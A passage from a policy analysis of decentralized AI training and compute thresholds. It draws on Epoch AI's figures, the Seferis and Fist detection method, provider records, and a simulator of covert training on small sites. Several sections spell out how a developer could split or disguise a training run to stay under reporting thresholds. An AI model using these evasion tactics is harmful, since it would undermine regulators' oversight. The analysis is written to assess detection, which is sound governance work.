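The gap in speed is similar. Epoch AI puts the network that trained Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second and a frontier data center at about 3 × 10^20, or about 300 times faster. But the settings that Lidin and colleagues published imply a much slower network. In each round, 20 learners each took 30 steps, with 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per step. That is 236 million tokens in all, or about 10^20 FLOP for a 72-billion-parameter model. A round lasted a little over 21 minutes, including the exchange of updates,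 so the network performed about 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second of useful training. Epoch AI's figure is 11 times higher, perhaps because it reflects the hardware's rated speed. Using the lower figure, a frontier data center is almost 4,000 times faster.

### Whether pooled training could catch up

Epoch AI finds that the compute used in decentralized runs has grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs have recently grown 5-fold a year. If both trends held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four every year. The time to close it would be

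years = log(gap) / log(20/5)

A 1,000-fold gap would take 5 years and a 2,000-fold gap 5.5 years. Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years.

The 20-fold annual rate is high largely because it starts from so little compute. If the 600,000-fold increase ended at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range for recent runs, it began at 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 17 minutes. More recent growth looks slower. Prime Intellect reported on INTELLECT-1 in December 2024, and Covenant-72B followed 15 months later with eight times the compute. That is about 5-fold growth a year, the same as the frontier, so the gap would not have closed over this period, although two runs are weak evidence of a trend.

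If frontier runs grow 5-fold a year for the five and a half years in the catch-up estimate, they would reach 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP, about 7,000 times the compute used for Grok 4. A pooled run would have to be just as large to catch up. Epoch AI concludes that pooled training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, mainly because developers will struggle to gather enough hardware.

Epoch AI looked at the total supply of AI chips and at two existing networks to judge how much hardware decentralized projects could gather. It counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide, while the largest data centers held about 300,000. Much of the worldwide capacity may sit idle at times, but Epoch AI thinks these projects could obtain only a fraction of it.

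Folding@home, the first network, is a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move. At its peak, its members' computers performed 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A hundred days at that speed would come to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 40 times the compute of Covenant-72B. Epoch AI compares that total to models of the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation.

This comparison favors pooled training. Folding@home's volunteers can simulate separate pieces of a problem with little communication, whereas machines training one model must keep exchanging data. The calculation also assumes that participation stays at its peak for 100 days, while Covenant AI had to extend its schedule because too few people joined. If a network of this size matched the 63 percent efficiency of Pluralis's run, it would do the work of a conventional run of about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 1/40 of the estimate for Grok 4.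 Most volunteers' computers also couldn't hold a full copy of a large model, so the project would have to divide the model among them, which nobody has done with a model near that scale.

Epoch AI's second comparison is with Bitcoin, whose computers and infrastructure it values at about $30 billion, based on one mining company's published costs. The same money would pay for an AI data center of about a gigawatt, enough to train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

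Bitcoin shows that a decentralized network can attract this much investment, but its mining chips can do only one kind of calculation, so their owners would have to buy new hardware to train models. Deciding whom to pay is also easier in Bitcoin, because anyone can verify a miner's result almost instantly, while Covenant AI needed elaborate tests to detect bad or copied work. Spending the $30 billion on many small sites instead of a single data center would also make training less efficient. With the 6-fold loss that Epoch AI projects for 10,000 learners, 3 × 10^27 FLOP would be equivalent to about 5 × 10^26 on a single cluster, which is Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. An internet run on the scale of Bitcoin could therefore match the training compute of a 2025 frontier model, but only if investors paid for it as they have paid for Bitcoin.

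From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that pooled runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute than today's, and that their fast growth could last three to six years. If they grew 20-fold a year, they would reach the lower limit in about 16 months and the upper one in less than three years, so growth would have to slow well before the five and a half years needed to catch up with the frontier.

Legal thresholds are fixed, so a pooled run can pass them without catching up with the frontier. Covenant-72B used about half the 10^24 FLOP at which the draft treaty's ban begins. If the compute used in pooled runs grew 5-fold a year from there, it would pass the EU's 10^25 threshold in about two years and the 10^26 threshold in California's law in a little over three. At 20-fold a year, it would pass the EU's threshold in one year and California's in less than two.

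### One company, several data centers

Large companies can split training runs across sites without recruiting volunteers or tolerating slow connections. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5, and Google has done it too. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings with ordinary data parallelism, so splitting the run should not have reduced the model's quality. In May 2025, Nvidia tested a similar approach on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

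Google DeepMind's 12-billion-parameter run is the main published example of a company using a low-communication method across distant regions. Douillard reports that connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s between the four regions were enough. Data centers can get such speeds from existing internet connections, without building a private network. Douillard also reports that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The average test scores he gives, 64.1 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4 for data parallelism, closely match the results of the earlier 5-billion-parameter experiment, so they provide little evidence about the quality of the larger model.

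Companies that build networks for AI data centers are working on much faster links, though no equipment can remove the delays that distance imposes. DriveNets (2026) announced that it had joined two clusters of Nvidia H200s, 52 miles apart, with 111.2 terabits per second of bandwidth. It calls this the first commercial deployment of its kind, but the announcement describes tests of the network and no training run. Under the 2023 US order, the two sites would have been separate clusters, though the later Commerce proposal might have counted them as one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, Google plans to use a network called Virgo to run a whole campus of data centers as one system, and Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to connect different regions.

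### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Epoch AI has worked out how a wealthy company could build a 10-gigawatt cluster if it could not get that much electricity in one place. The company would build data centers beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connect them with 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs. If these ran at 30 percent of their theoretical speed, they would complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days.

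The model in this example has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI calculates the time available for communication as follows:

1. The sites process 1.1 billion tokens in each step, so the whole run takes about 1.8 million steps.
2. To finish in 100 days, the sites must complete each step in about 4.8 seconds.
3. Epoch AI allows the exchange of gradients to take 5 percent of that time, or about a quarter of a second. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would last only five days longer.
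4. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometers of fiber, which leaves more than 200 milliseconds for sending the data.
5. Links of 6 petabits per second (6 million Gbit/s) between neighboring sites would complete the exchange in about 220 milliseconds.

These links would have 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that they would cost only about $410 million. Laying the fiber accounts for about $290 million, and the switches for most of the rest. By comparison, the data centers would cost more than $90 billion and the servers another $150 billion.

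The result depends on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from smaller experiments. DeepSeek-V3, its example of a large published run, used at most 63 million tokens per step. If the 10-gigawatt run were limited to the same batch size, it would need about 32 million steps, each lasting less than 0.3 seconds. An exchange of 0.22 seconds per step would then take almost as long as the training and could add about 80 days to the run. The developer could avoid much of this delay by overlapping communication with training or by merging less often, as in DiLoCo, though this might reduce the model's quality.

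Epoch AI doesn't claim that these plants would be available. It expects companies to prefer large single campuses as long as they can get the power, because a network adds points of failure, complicates the engineering and requires permits in several states. New training methods might also require faster communication than distant sites can provide. But utilities are wary of committing several gigawatts to one customer, and requests for more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to build single sites first and spread out once they need more than about 10 gigawatts.

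If a run were divided among 23 sites, every site would still exceed the US order's cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second. The smallest, at 300 megawatts, would have a theoretical speed of about 6 × 10^20. A developer would have to divide the cluster into about 200 sites to bring each below the threshold, and each would still draw around 50 megawatts.

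## Dividing a run among several cloud providers

A company that trains across its own data centers is responsible for all of them, but a developer who rents chips can split one training run among several cloud providers, each of which sees only its own share. According to *Flop Around and Find Out*, compute thresholds today rely entirely on developers' own reports. Cloud providers' records could be an independent check on developers who rent, but only if someone can recognize that the separate shares belong to one run.

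### A 10^26 FLOP run at eight providers

Suppose a developer wants a model as good as a single cluster could make with 10^26 FLOP, and wants it in 100 days. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in that time, so a single cluster would need about 29,000 of them. (Heim and colleagues give around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent, but at 10^15 operations per second those inputs come to about 38,000.)

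If the developer rents from eight providers and runs one learner at each, the total rises to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, based on Epoch AI's estimate of a 1.5-fold loss. Each provider supplies about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP on about 5,400 H100s. The model is still above the European and Californian thresholds, so the developer's own duties don't change. No country has a provider cap in force. If one required providers to report any customer who used more than 10^26 FLOP, none of the eight would have to report this developer, but all eight would if the cap were 10^25 FLOP.

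By Epoch AI's rule, the loss for M learners is M^0.195. If a run would take C on a single cluster, each provider's share is

share = C × M^0.195 / M

The table applies this to the 10^26 FLOP run.

| Providers | Total compute (FLOP) | Share of each provider (FLOP) | H100s at each provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 28,900 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 16,600 |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
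| 18 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 9.8 × 10^24 | 2,800 |
| 306 | 3.1 × 10^26 | Just under 10^24 | 290 |

Two providers are enough to bring each one's share below 10^26, but it takes 18 to get below 10^25 and about 306 to get below 10^24. Lowering the cap from 10^25 to 10^24 multiplies the number of providers by about 17 rather than 10, because every added learner wastes more compute.

The number of providers a developer needs also depends on how a cap counts compute. A provider knows exactly which chips it rented out and for how long, but it has to estimate how heavily the customer used them. If a cap applied to the peak capacity of the rented chips, each of the eight providers would record 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.9 × 10^25. The developer would then need four providers to stay under 10^26 and 55 to stay under 10^25. Such a cap would also affect more customers whose actual use never comes near the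 limit.

Heim and colleagues think a well-placed threshold could deter splitting. They assume that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold sits just above the current generation, a developer training the next one has to find more than ten providers with enough spare capacity, without attracting attention. After accounting for the losses from splitting, the developer needs 18 providers.

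The argument applies to developers at the frontier, but much less to a developer content with a model slightly above the threshold, who needs only two or three providers. Each provider would need to supply at most 29,000 H100s for 100 days, roughly a tenth of the capacity that Epoch AI found in the largest data centers.

### Running the pieces one after another

A developer can also use the eight providers in turn, with 29,000 H100s at each for 12.5 days. After each turn, the developer copies the partly trained weights and the optimizer's running averages to the next provider. For a model with 405 billion parameters, these total about 4.9 TB, which a 10 Gbit/s link can transfer in just over an hour. Only one cluster trains at a time, so dividing the run doesn't make training less efficient, and each provider supplies just 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP.

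*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this sequential approach the most straightforward and economically feasible way to evade a threshold, because only the logistics of the run change. (Fist also worked on the proposal by Heim and colleagues that the paper builds on.) A provider can learn little from the traffic, since it sees one large file leave at the end of the rental, as it would if an honest customer were collecting a finished model.

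Speed is a better clue to a divided run than total operations. Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate operations per second as well as the total, since a customer who rents 29,000 H100s for 12.5 days would reach 10^26 operations in 100 days at the same rate. A developer could avoid notice by renting only 5,400 chips at a time, but the run would then take 533 days, about 67 of them at each provider.

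With 5,400 chips at each provider, a developer trying to evade a provider cap can use low-communication training to run the pieces in parallel, which shortens the run from 533 days to 100. The developer has to pay for 50% more compute, though, and keep the sites in contact throughout.

### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues described providers' records using privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They also judged how easily a customer could falsify each kind of record.

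| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines in the cluster | Yes, for maintenance | To some extent, probably with slower training |
| Data entering and leaving the cluster | Yes, and some providers charge for it | Not assessed |
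| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | To some extent, probably with slower training |
| Code, training data, model settings | No | Not applicable |

In the example, each provider would know that a customer had about 5,400 H100s with fast links between them for 100 days, and that the chips were busy at a steady rate. It would also know how much data crossed the edge of the cluster and when. It would not know the model's number of parameters, the training text, or whether the weights also existed elsewhere. Providers design their services so that they normally can't inspect customers' code and data, and their contracts usually forbid it without permission or a legal order.

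In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to stand out by its use of tens of thousands of chips, fairly constant activity, characteristic traffic inside the cluster and little traffic with the outside. A single provider can easily notice a run spread over several of its own data centers, because it holds all the records. They regard a run split among different providers as harder to detect, since nobody has the complete records.

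### A method for linking the pieces

Seferis and Fist propose a way to combine what the providers know. It rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run.
2. Providers can record the chips, duration, bandwidth and data traffic of each job without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
4. Providers can report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a regulator, using identifiers in place of names.
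5. A developer wants its model within about 18 months. If detection forces the run to take three years or more, Seferis and Fist count that as success, since the rest of the field will have moved on.

The method starts with a classifier that sorts jobs at each provider:

1. The provider asks the customer what the job is for. If the customer answers "training", the provider records it as training.
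2. Otherwise, the provider calculates how many operations the rented chips could perform in total, how many per second, and how fast the links between the machines are.
3. If all three figures exceed set limits, the provider classifies the job as training. If only one or two do, the job is "potentially training". If none do, it is not training.

Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations per job when the legal threshold is 10^26, so that a piece of a run with a hundredth of the threshold compute still reaches the limit. They would set the limit on speed so low that training a frontier model below it would take three to four years. They argue that customers can't evade these tests by disguising a training job, because they can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training requires.

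A second procedure adds up each customer's jobs:

1. For every period of time, it gathers all of the customer's jobs that could be training.
2. It adds together the jobs that ran one after another.
3. It adds together the jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. It adds sequential and parallel jobs that exchanged enough data to belong together.
5. If any of these sums exceeds the legal threshold or the speed limit, someone inspects the customer.

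In the eight-provider example, each provider would flag its customer for exceeding the speed limit, without knowing about the other seven providers or measuring any traffic between them. To keep a 10^26 FLOP run from finishing in less than three years, the limit has to be about 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 1,000 H100s at peak speed, and each piece has 5,400. The sequential version would also exceed the limit. The developer would have to use more than 60 providers to bring each parallel piece below it, and the method would then depend on adding the pieces together.

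Flagging a customer doesn't prove a violation, however. An inspector who visited one of the eight providers would find a customer training a model with 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is legal and needs no report under a 10^26 threshold. To show that the same model is also training elsewhere, the inspector would need the other providers' records or the customer's cooperation.

The speed limit would also flag many honest customers. A thousand H100s are about 1/15,000 of the world's AI computing capacity by Epoch AI's count, and many companies that run finished models for the public use more than that. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. But many more companies rent 1,000 chips, and inspecting all of them would be expensive.

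Seferis and Fist reason from assumptions and did not test the method on real jobs. The rest of their method depends on the classifier. Earlier studies showed that software can tell undisguised AI jobs from other computing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) also tested disguised jobs, on machines with up to eight GPUs. Its classifier, which is more elaborate than the one Seferis and Fist propose, recognized training with 98.2 percent accuracy overall but only 43 to 87 percent on the hardest disguised jobs.

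### Whether the traffic reveals a split run

The method can link parallel pieces of a run only if the providers notice data passing between them. Seferis and Fist had in mind copies of the model that exchange data about as large as the model itself, normally after every training step. They knew of DiLoCo but considered it a minor threat. They wrote that even if developers cut communication a thousandfold, the remaining traffic would be very large and easy to detect, and that the exchanges would recur at regular intervals. The experiments they knew of had also used four servers with eight GPUs each, about a thousandth of frontier scale.

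Later methods have cut the traffic much further. Suppose the eight sites train a 405-billion-parameter model, merge every 100 steps and process 4 million tokens each per step. A step takes about 4.5 seconds, so the sites merge every 7.5 minutes, or about 19,000 times in 100 days. With the 150-fold compression that Lidin and colleagues used for Covenant-72B, each site's update is 11 GB.

| How the sites exchange updates | One update | Sent by each site in 100 days |
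|---|---|---|
| Every step, uncompressed | 1.6 TB | 3.1 million TB |
| Every 500 steps, uncompressed | 1.6 TB | 6,200 TB |
| Every 100 steps, compressed 150-fold | 11 GB | 210 TB |

The last row is a reduction of about 15,000 times, well beyond the 1,000 times that Seferis and Fist considered. Each site would send about 200 Mbit/s on average, twice the speed of a 100 Mbit/s home connection. It would receive seven times that much if it downloaded the other sites' updates separately.

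Whether the method detects this depends on how much traffic it allows between two jobs. Seferis and Fist say that regulators should multiply the size of a frontier model by the number of updates, then reduce the result by "few orders of magnitude" for safety. A thousandfold reduction from 3.1 million TB gives a limit of about 3,100 TB, which is above even the total that one site sends and receives, about 1,700 TB. A ten-thousandfold reduction gives a limit of 310 TB, which two sites exchanging updates directly would exceed with about 420 TB in both directions.

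Seferis and Fist have a better reply, which doesn't depend on a volume limit. They write that a training run normally "should not exchange any data to the outside world", so a provider can treat any job as suspicious if it looks like training and sends data out. By that standard, 210 TB is a lot, even though compression makes it small compared with the traffic of ordinary data parallelism. Few customers rent 5,400 H100s for months, so the provider could ask each of them where the data are going.

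Outside traffic is weak evidence of a split run because legitimate training runs also send data out. A company that backed up its partly trained model with another provider every day would send 4.9 TB a day, or 490 TB in 100 days, more than double what the split run sends. A provider might tell the two apart because a backup flows in one direction, while the sites in a split run both send and receive. But some companies openly train across several data centers, and contributors to public runs such as INTELLECT-1 routinely exchange updates. Outside traffic is a reason to ask the customer questions, though it would usually have an innocent explanation.

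A provider may also be unable to see that two jobs are exchanging data. Covenant-72B's participants, for example, exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's storage. Records of such a run would show several customers connected to the same storage company but not to one another. The regulator could detect such runs by including storage companies in the scheme, but would then have to distinguish them from backups.

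The timing of the exchanges is a weaker clue than Seferis and Fist suggest. Kryś and colleagues think developers could probably mask it, since even small changes to the interval between merges blur the pattern. Some developers will blur it unintentionally by using Streaming DiLoCo, which splits one large transfer every few minutes into fragments sent in an almost steady flow. The total volume stays the same, so this smoothing would not affect a provider that adds up traffic over weeks.

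Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails when the pieces of a training run need almost no communication with each other. Their example is a mixture-of-experts model, in which separate parts called experts each handle some of the tokens. In 2024, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained experts independently, then combined them and fine-tuned the result. If each expert were trained with a different provider, each provider would see an ordinary, self-contained training job. Seferis and Fist note that nobody has shown this to work at frontier scale. They add that detection would become harder still if a hundred small pieces worked as well as ten large ones, and that regulators might then need proof from the hardware itself of what the chips had computed.

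Most of reinforcement learning needs no exchange of gradients, so it already comes closer to this than pretraining does. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, which otherwise expresses little concern about detection, gives the growing importance of reinforcement learning as the main reason its conclusion might not last.

### How many companies could take part

The assumption of fewer than ten capable providers counts only companies that can host a whole frontier run, but a split run needs far fewer chips from each one. In the example, the number of H100s each provider needs falls from 29,000 to 5,400 with eight providers and to 2,800 with 18. Seferis and Fist write that the precise number of providers isn't important, but their argument that sharing information would be easy depends on only a few companies needing to talk to one another.

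Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that fears about split training were overstated. Only around a dozen companies own data centers that can deliver enough compute for frontier models, even across several locations. They think this leaves very few companies to watch, and that a government program for sharing information among providers could stop a developer from hiding a run by dividing it.

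More providers sell compute in smaller amounts. The consultancy Copenhagen Economics (2025), in research done between April and June of that year, found many providers of computing power for generative AI, several of them new and growing fast, and buyers who used more than one. It didn't count how many could supply 5,000 or 1,000 modern chips to a single customer, but the number is very probably above ten. The first assumption is therefore weakest for the type of run that the method is meant to catch.

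Much of the disagreement about detection comes from different assumptions about the size of the pieces. Heim and Pilz consider runs that only a few giant companies can supply. Rahman, who is much more doubtful about detection, examines groups of at most 16 H100-equivalents. The eight-provider run falls between these cases. Each piece is large enough for its provider to notice but too small to exceed a 10^26 threshold by itself.

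### Providers and internet carriers

A cloud provider sees different parts of a run than an internet carrier does. The provider knows who is paying, which chips the customer has, how long they have been running and how busy they are. It can ask the customer for an explanation or look up past rentals. It can also cut the customer off at any time, which *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) emphasizes as an advantage over controls on chip sales.

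A carrier sees the traffic between the sites but knows almost nothing about the sites themselves. If the developer encrypts the updates, the carrier can record only the addresses, the times and the amount of data. A 200 Mbit/s flow between two data centers could be model updates, backups, video or scientific data, so a carrier that searched for split runs by volume alone would have to investigate a huge amount of ordinary traffic.

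The two kinds of record are most useful together. The provider can say that a customer at a certain address has 5,400 busy H100s, and the traffic records can show which other addresses it keeps contacting. Kryś and colleagues think combining data volume with internet addresses might reveal parallel splitting, but that this will be difficult unless providers share information.

Without a provider, the regulator has much less evidence. Rahman expects that when sites are too small to stand out by their heat or electricity use, enforcement will have to rely on monitoring networks and on people observing the sites in person. Even after finding a site, he warns, a regulator might not be able to prove that it was part of a split run. This is easier to prove with rented hardware, because the provider still has records of payments, hours and traffic after the customer leaves.

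### What sharing information would require

The providers would first need a common way to identify customers. Seferis and Fist's procedure sums the jobs of one customer, so it would not combine the eight accounts if they belonged to eight companies that appear unrelated. Heim and colleagues recommend checks like those that banks make on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on whoever ultimately owns the customer. They warn that AI tools are making fake identity documents easier to produce. Using identifiers instead of names protects customers' privacy, but every provider must use the same identifier for the same owner, so a central body would probably have to issue them.

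Providers would also have to report jobs far below the legal threshold. If they reported only customers above 10^26 FLOP, a regulator would receive no reports from the eight providers. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends monitoring use below the threshold partly for this reason. At the 10^24 level that Seferis and Fist suggest, a customer would have to be reported after using about 290 H100s for 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed, or 116 if the provider counted peak capacity. The reports would need to cover the number of chips, the dates, the estimated compute and the outside addresses the job exchanged data with.

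Cloud providers are rivals, and details of their customers' training runs are commercially valuable, so Heim and colleagues caution that sharing those details could raise antitrust problems. They suggest a technical system that would share only the necessary facts. Reporting on foreign customers is also vulnerable to challenge under privacy law. European courts have struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States.

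The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in June that US cloud providers have no binding obligation to verify their customers or share such information with the government. Providers probably know something about their largest customers, but CNAS does not consider this informal awareness a substitute for a reporting system.

The US proposal for foreign customers would not have solved the problem of splitting a run among providers either. According to ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, a provider would have had fifteen days to report any transaction it knew had resulted, or could result, in a foreign customer training a model above the threshold. The report would have included the compute, the expected start and end dates and the security of the weights. The same duty would have applied to the provider's foreign resellers. But a provider that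 supplied an eighth of a run would have had no reason to know that the whole run was large enough to report.

A scheme also has to include most of the providers that a developer might use. In the example, each of the eight providers would report 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the regulator would need at least six reports for the sum to pass 10^26. Heim and colleagues therefore want an international arrangement modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. They acknowledge that some governments may prefer to attract AI companies with lighter oversight. If three of the eight providers were in such countries, the other five could report everything they knew and the total would still be only about 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would look like a legal run.

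## Training on owned hardware outside provider reporting

Provider reporting covers only rented chips, so even a complete set of reports would omit a run that a developer trained on its own chips. This gap matters more when the sites are small. A company can't hide a few enormous campuses, but an actor with many small sites might escape notice and might also stay below a cluster threshold.

### Companies with their own campuses

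Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. They rent out much of it, and provider reports could cover the rented part. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, Epoch AI finds. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to companies that own huge amounts of hardware, and xAI owned most of its computing power before SpaceX bought the company. Provider reporting would therefore cover training runs by OpenAI and Anthropic but miss most of those by Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

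Provider reporting could come to cover a smaller share of training compute. Epoch AI's *FAQ* mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both want their own computing power, and that Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's TPU chips in 2026. Heim and colleagues propose applying the same duties to compute that a company supplies to itself. This would formally close the gap, but the company would be reporting on itself.

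A regulator can find the largest owned sites without provider reports. Epoch AI lists 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. The largest by power is a 1,037-megawatt site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. The largest by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, and holds about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. At 40 percent of its peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than three days.

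Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how outsiders can estimate a data center's power and number of chips. Researchers start from news reports, company statements and satellite images. They can tell AI data centers from warehouses and factories by the rows of cooling units outside or on the roof, the lines of backup diesel generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Local permits often give the number of generators and sometimes include the building plans. The researchers estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, then its number of chips from the power and what they know of the owner's purchases. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. They expect about 80 percent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

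Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent, and acknowledges that it can miss sites below 100 megawatts. Such sites can still be large by the standards of compute rules. With as much computing capacity per megawatt as Colossus 2, a 100-megawatt site would hold about 118,000 H100-equivalents and could perform 10^26 FLOP in under a month. The US order of 2023 set its cluster threshold at roughly this size, so a company that stayed just below it would also have been harder to find from outside.

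Satellite images show how much a site could compute, but not what it computes or for whom. Epoch AI often doesn't know who uses a given data center, because AI companies and data center owners keep their rental deals secret. This is less of a problem with a large company, because the model threshold already applies to it and a regulator who knows it owns a million chips knows whom to question.

### Combining owned and rented hardware

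Some developers both own and rent hardware. Meta owns one of the world's largest fleets and has also signed deals to rent capacity from Google and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI. If such a developer split a training run between its own sites and rented ones, the providers' records would cover only the rented part.

In the eight-provider example, the reported total falls short of 10^26 FLOP if three of the providers are in countries that don't report, or if the developer trains three of the eight learners on its own chips. A duty to report owned clusters would fill the gap only if it covered clusters as small as about 5,400 H100s, far below the roughly 100,000 where the US order's threshold began.

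Rahman points to a related weakness in chip registers. Low-communication methods tolerate several types of hardware in one run, so a developer could add older, unregistered chips to new ones that the regulator tracks. The unregistered share need not be large. A developer who declared a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed the European threshold with little more than 10^24 FLOP of undeclared compute. This matters only for runs already close to a limit, and only if the extra chips are missing from the register.

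### A simulated run on small sites

The other kind of owner has many small sites. MIRI's draft treaty forbids training across them because it treats chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. But its drafters also relied on slow connections to make such training impractical. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), they set the limit for links between machines at 25 Gbit/s because this is slower than the networks in AI data centers and faster than almost any internet connection elsewhere.

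Rahman built a simulator to test this assumption. In his scenario, a government requires reports of large training runs and large clusters, and a well-funded developer keeps every site below the cluster threshold and does not report the model. Each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents, the treaty's limit and the strictest in the literature. The sites communicate at 100 Mbit/s with a 100-millisecond delay. The developer wants a model about as large as Llama 3.1-405B. Rahman considers only pretraining, since fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are easier to distribute across sites.

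The scenario assumes a government that monitors internet traffic, electricity and water use, satellite images and heat, and inspects suspicious buildings. In the simulation, this monitoring and inspection serve only to justify the limits on sites and links. Rahman does not calculate the chance of detection, so his results describe what a developer could train if nobody found the sites.

He gives the developer 740 days. The limit comes from an argument that a very long run defeats its own purpose, because a competitor who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will finish first. The longest sensible run is

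T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, of the efficiency of training methods, and of spending on AI. The rates enter as natural logarithms, so threefold growth counts as 1.10. Rahman puts today's rates at 1.37-fold, 3-fold and 3.5-fold, which add up to 2.67 and give a limit of about four and a half months. Under a treaty that slowed AI development, he assumes growth of 6, 50 and 3 percent. These add up to 0.49 and give two years.

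The 740-day figure therefore assumes that the treaty is in force. Rahman also uses it to calculate the cost of evading the European and Californian laws, but those laws already exist, and under today's conditions his formula gives four and a half months. In that time the same hardware would do less than a fifth of the work, so the developer would need at least five times as many sites. He argues that his configurations would exceed the thresholds by wide margins even in six months. That seems wrong for the configurations in his results table, which only just reach their targets in two years.

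### How the simulator discounts the compute

The simulator starts with the number of training operations the chips perform and multiplies it by an efficiency factor η to get local-equivalent compute, the amount a single cluster would need. It then multiplies again by a factor χ if the model is too small for its training:

local-equivalent compute = operations × η

quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

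The efficiency is itself a product,

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

and every factor lies between 0 and 1:

- η_H is the loss from merging infrequently. Rahman sets it to 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where H is the number of steps between merges and α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so merging every 50 steps costs about 8.5 percent. The loss is between 2 and 10 percent in the runs he models.
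- η_comp is the loss from compressing updates. He uses 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on Covenant-72B.
- η_rep is the loss from averaging learners that have drifted apart. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and accounts for most of the total in most of his runs.
- η_act applies only when several sites hold one copy of the model between them. It covers the damage from compressing the activations that the sites send one another.

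The factor χ comes from the finding that every amount of compute has a best balance between model size and the amount of training text. This balance is called Chinchilla-optimal, after a model DeepMind published in 2022, and is about 26 tokens per parameter in Rahman's figures. A small site has too little memory for a large model, so a developer who buys more sites can't simply train a bigger model. Much of the additional compute goes into training a small model on more text, which Rahman calls overtraining, and each further token improves the model less.

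In his run for 10^25 FLOP, 34 sites perform about 2.8 × 10^25 operations over 740 days. An η of 0.37 reduces this to 10^25 in local-equivalent terms. The model has 160 billion parameters and is trained on seven times as much text as would be optimal, which gives a second discount, χ, of 0.625. The resulting model is about as good as one a single cluster could train with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the operations performed.

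### Results

The table gives the main results. The operations performed are the local-equivalent compute divided by η.

| Target in local-equivalent compute | Sites | Hardware cost | Operations performed | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 2.8 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | 101 | $91 million | 8.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
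| Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10^25) | 625 | $441 million | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

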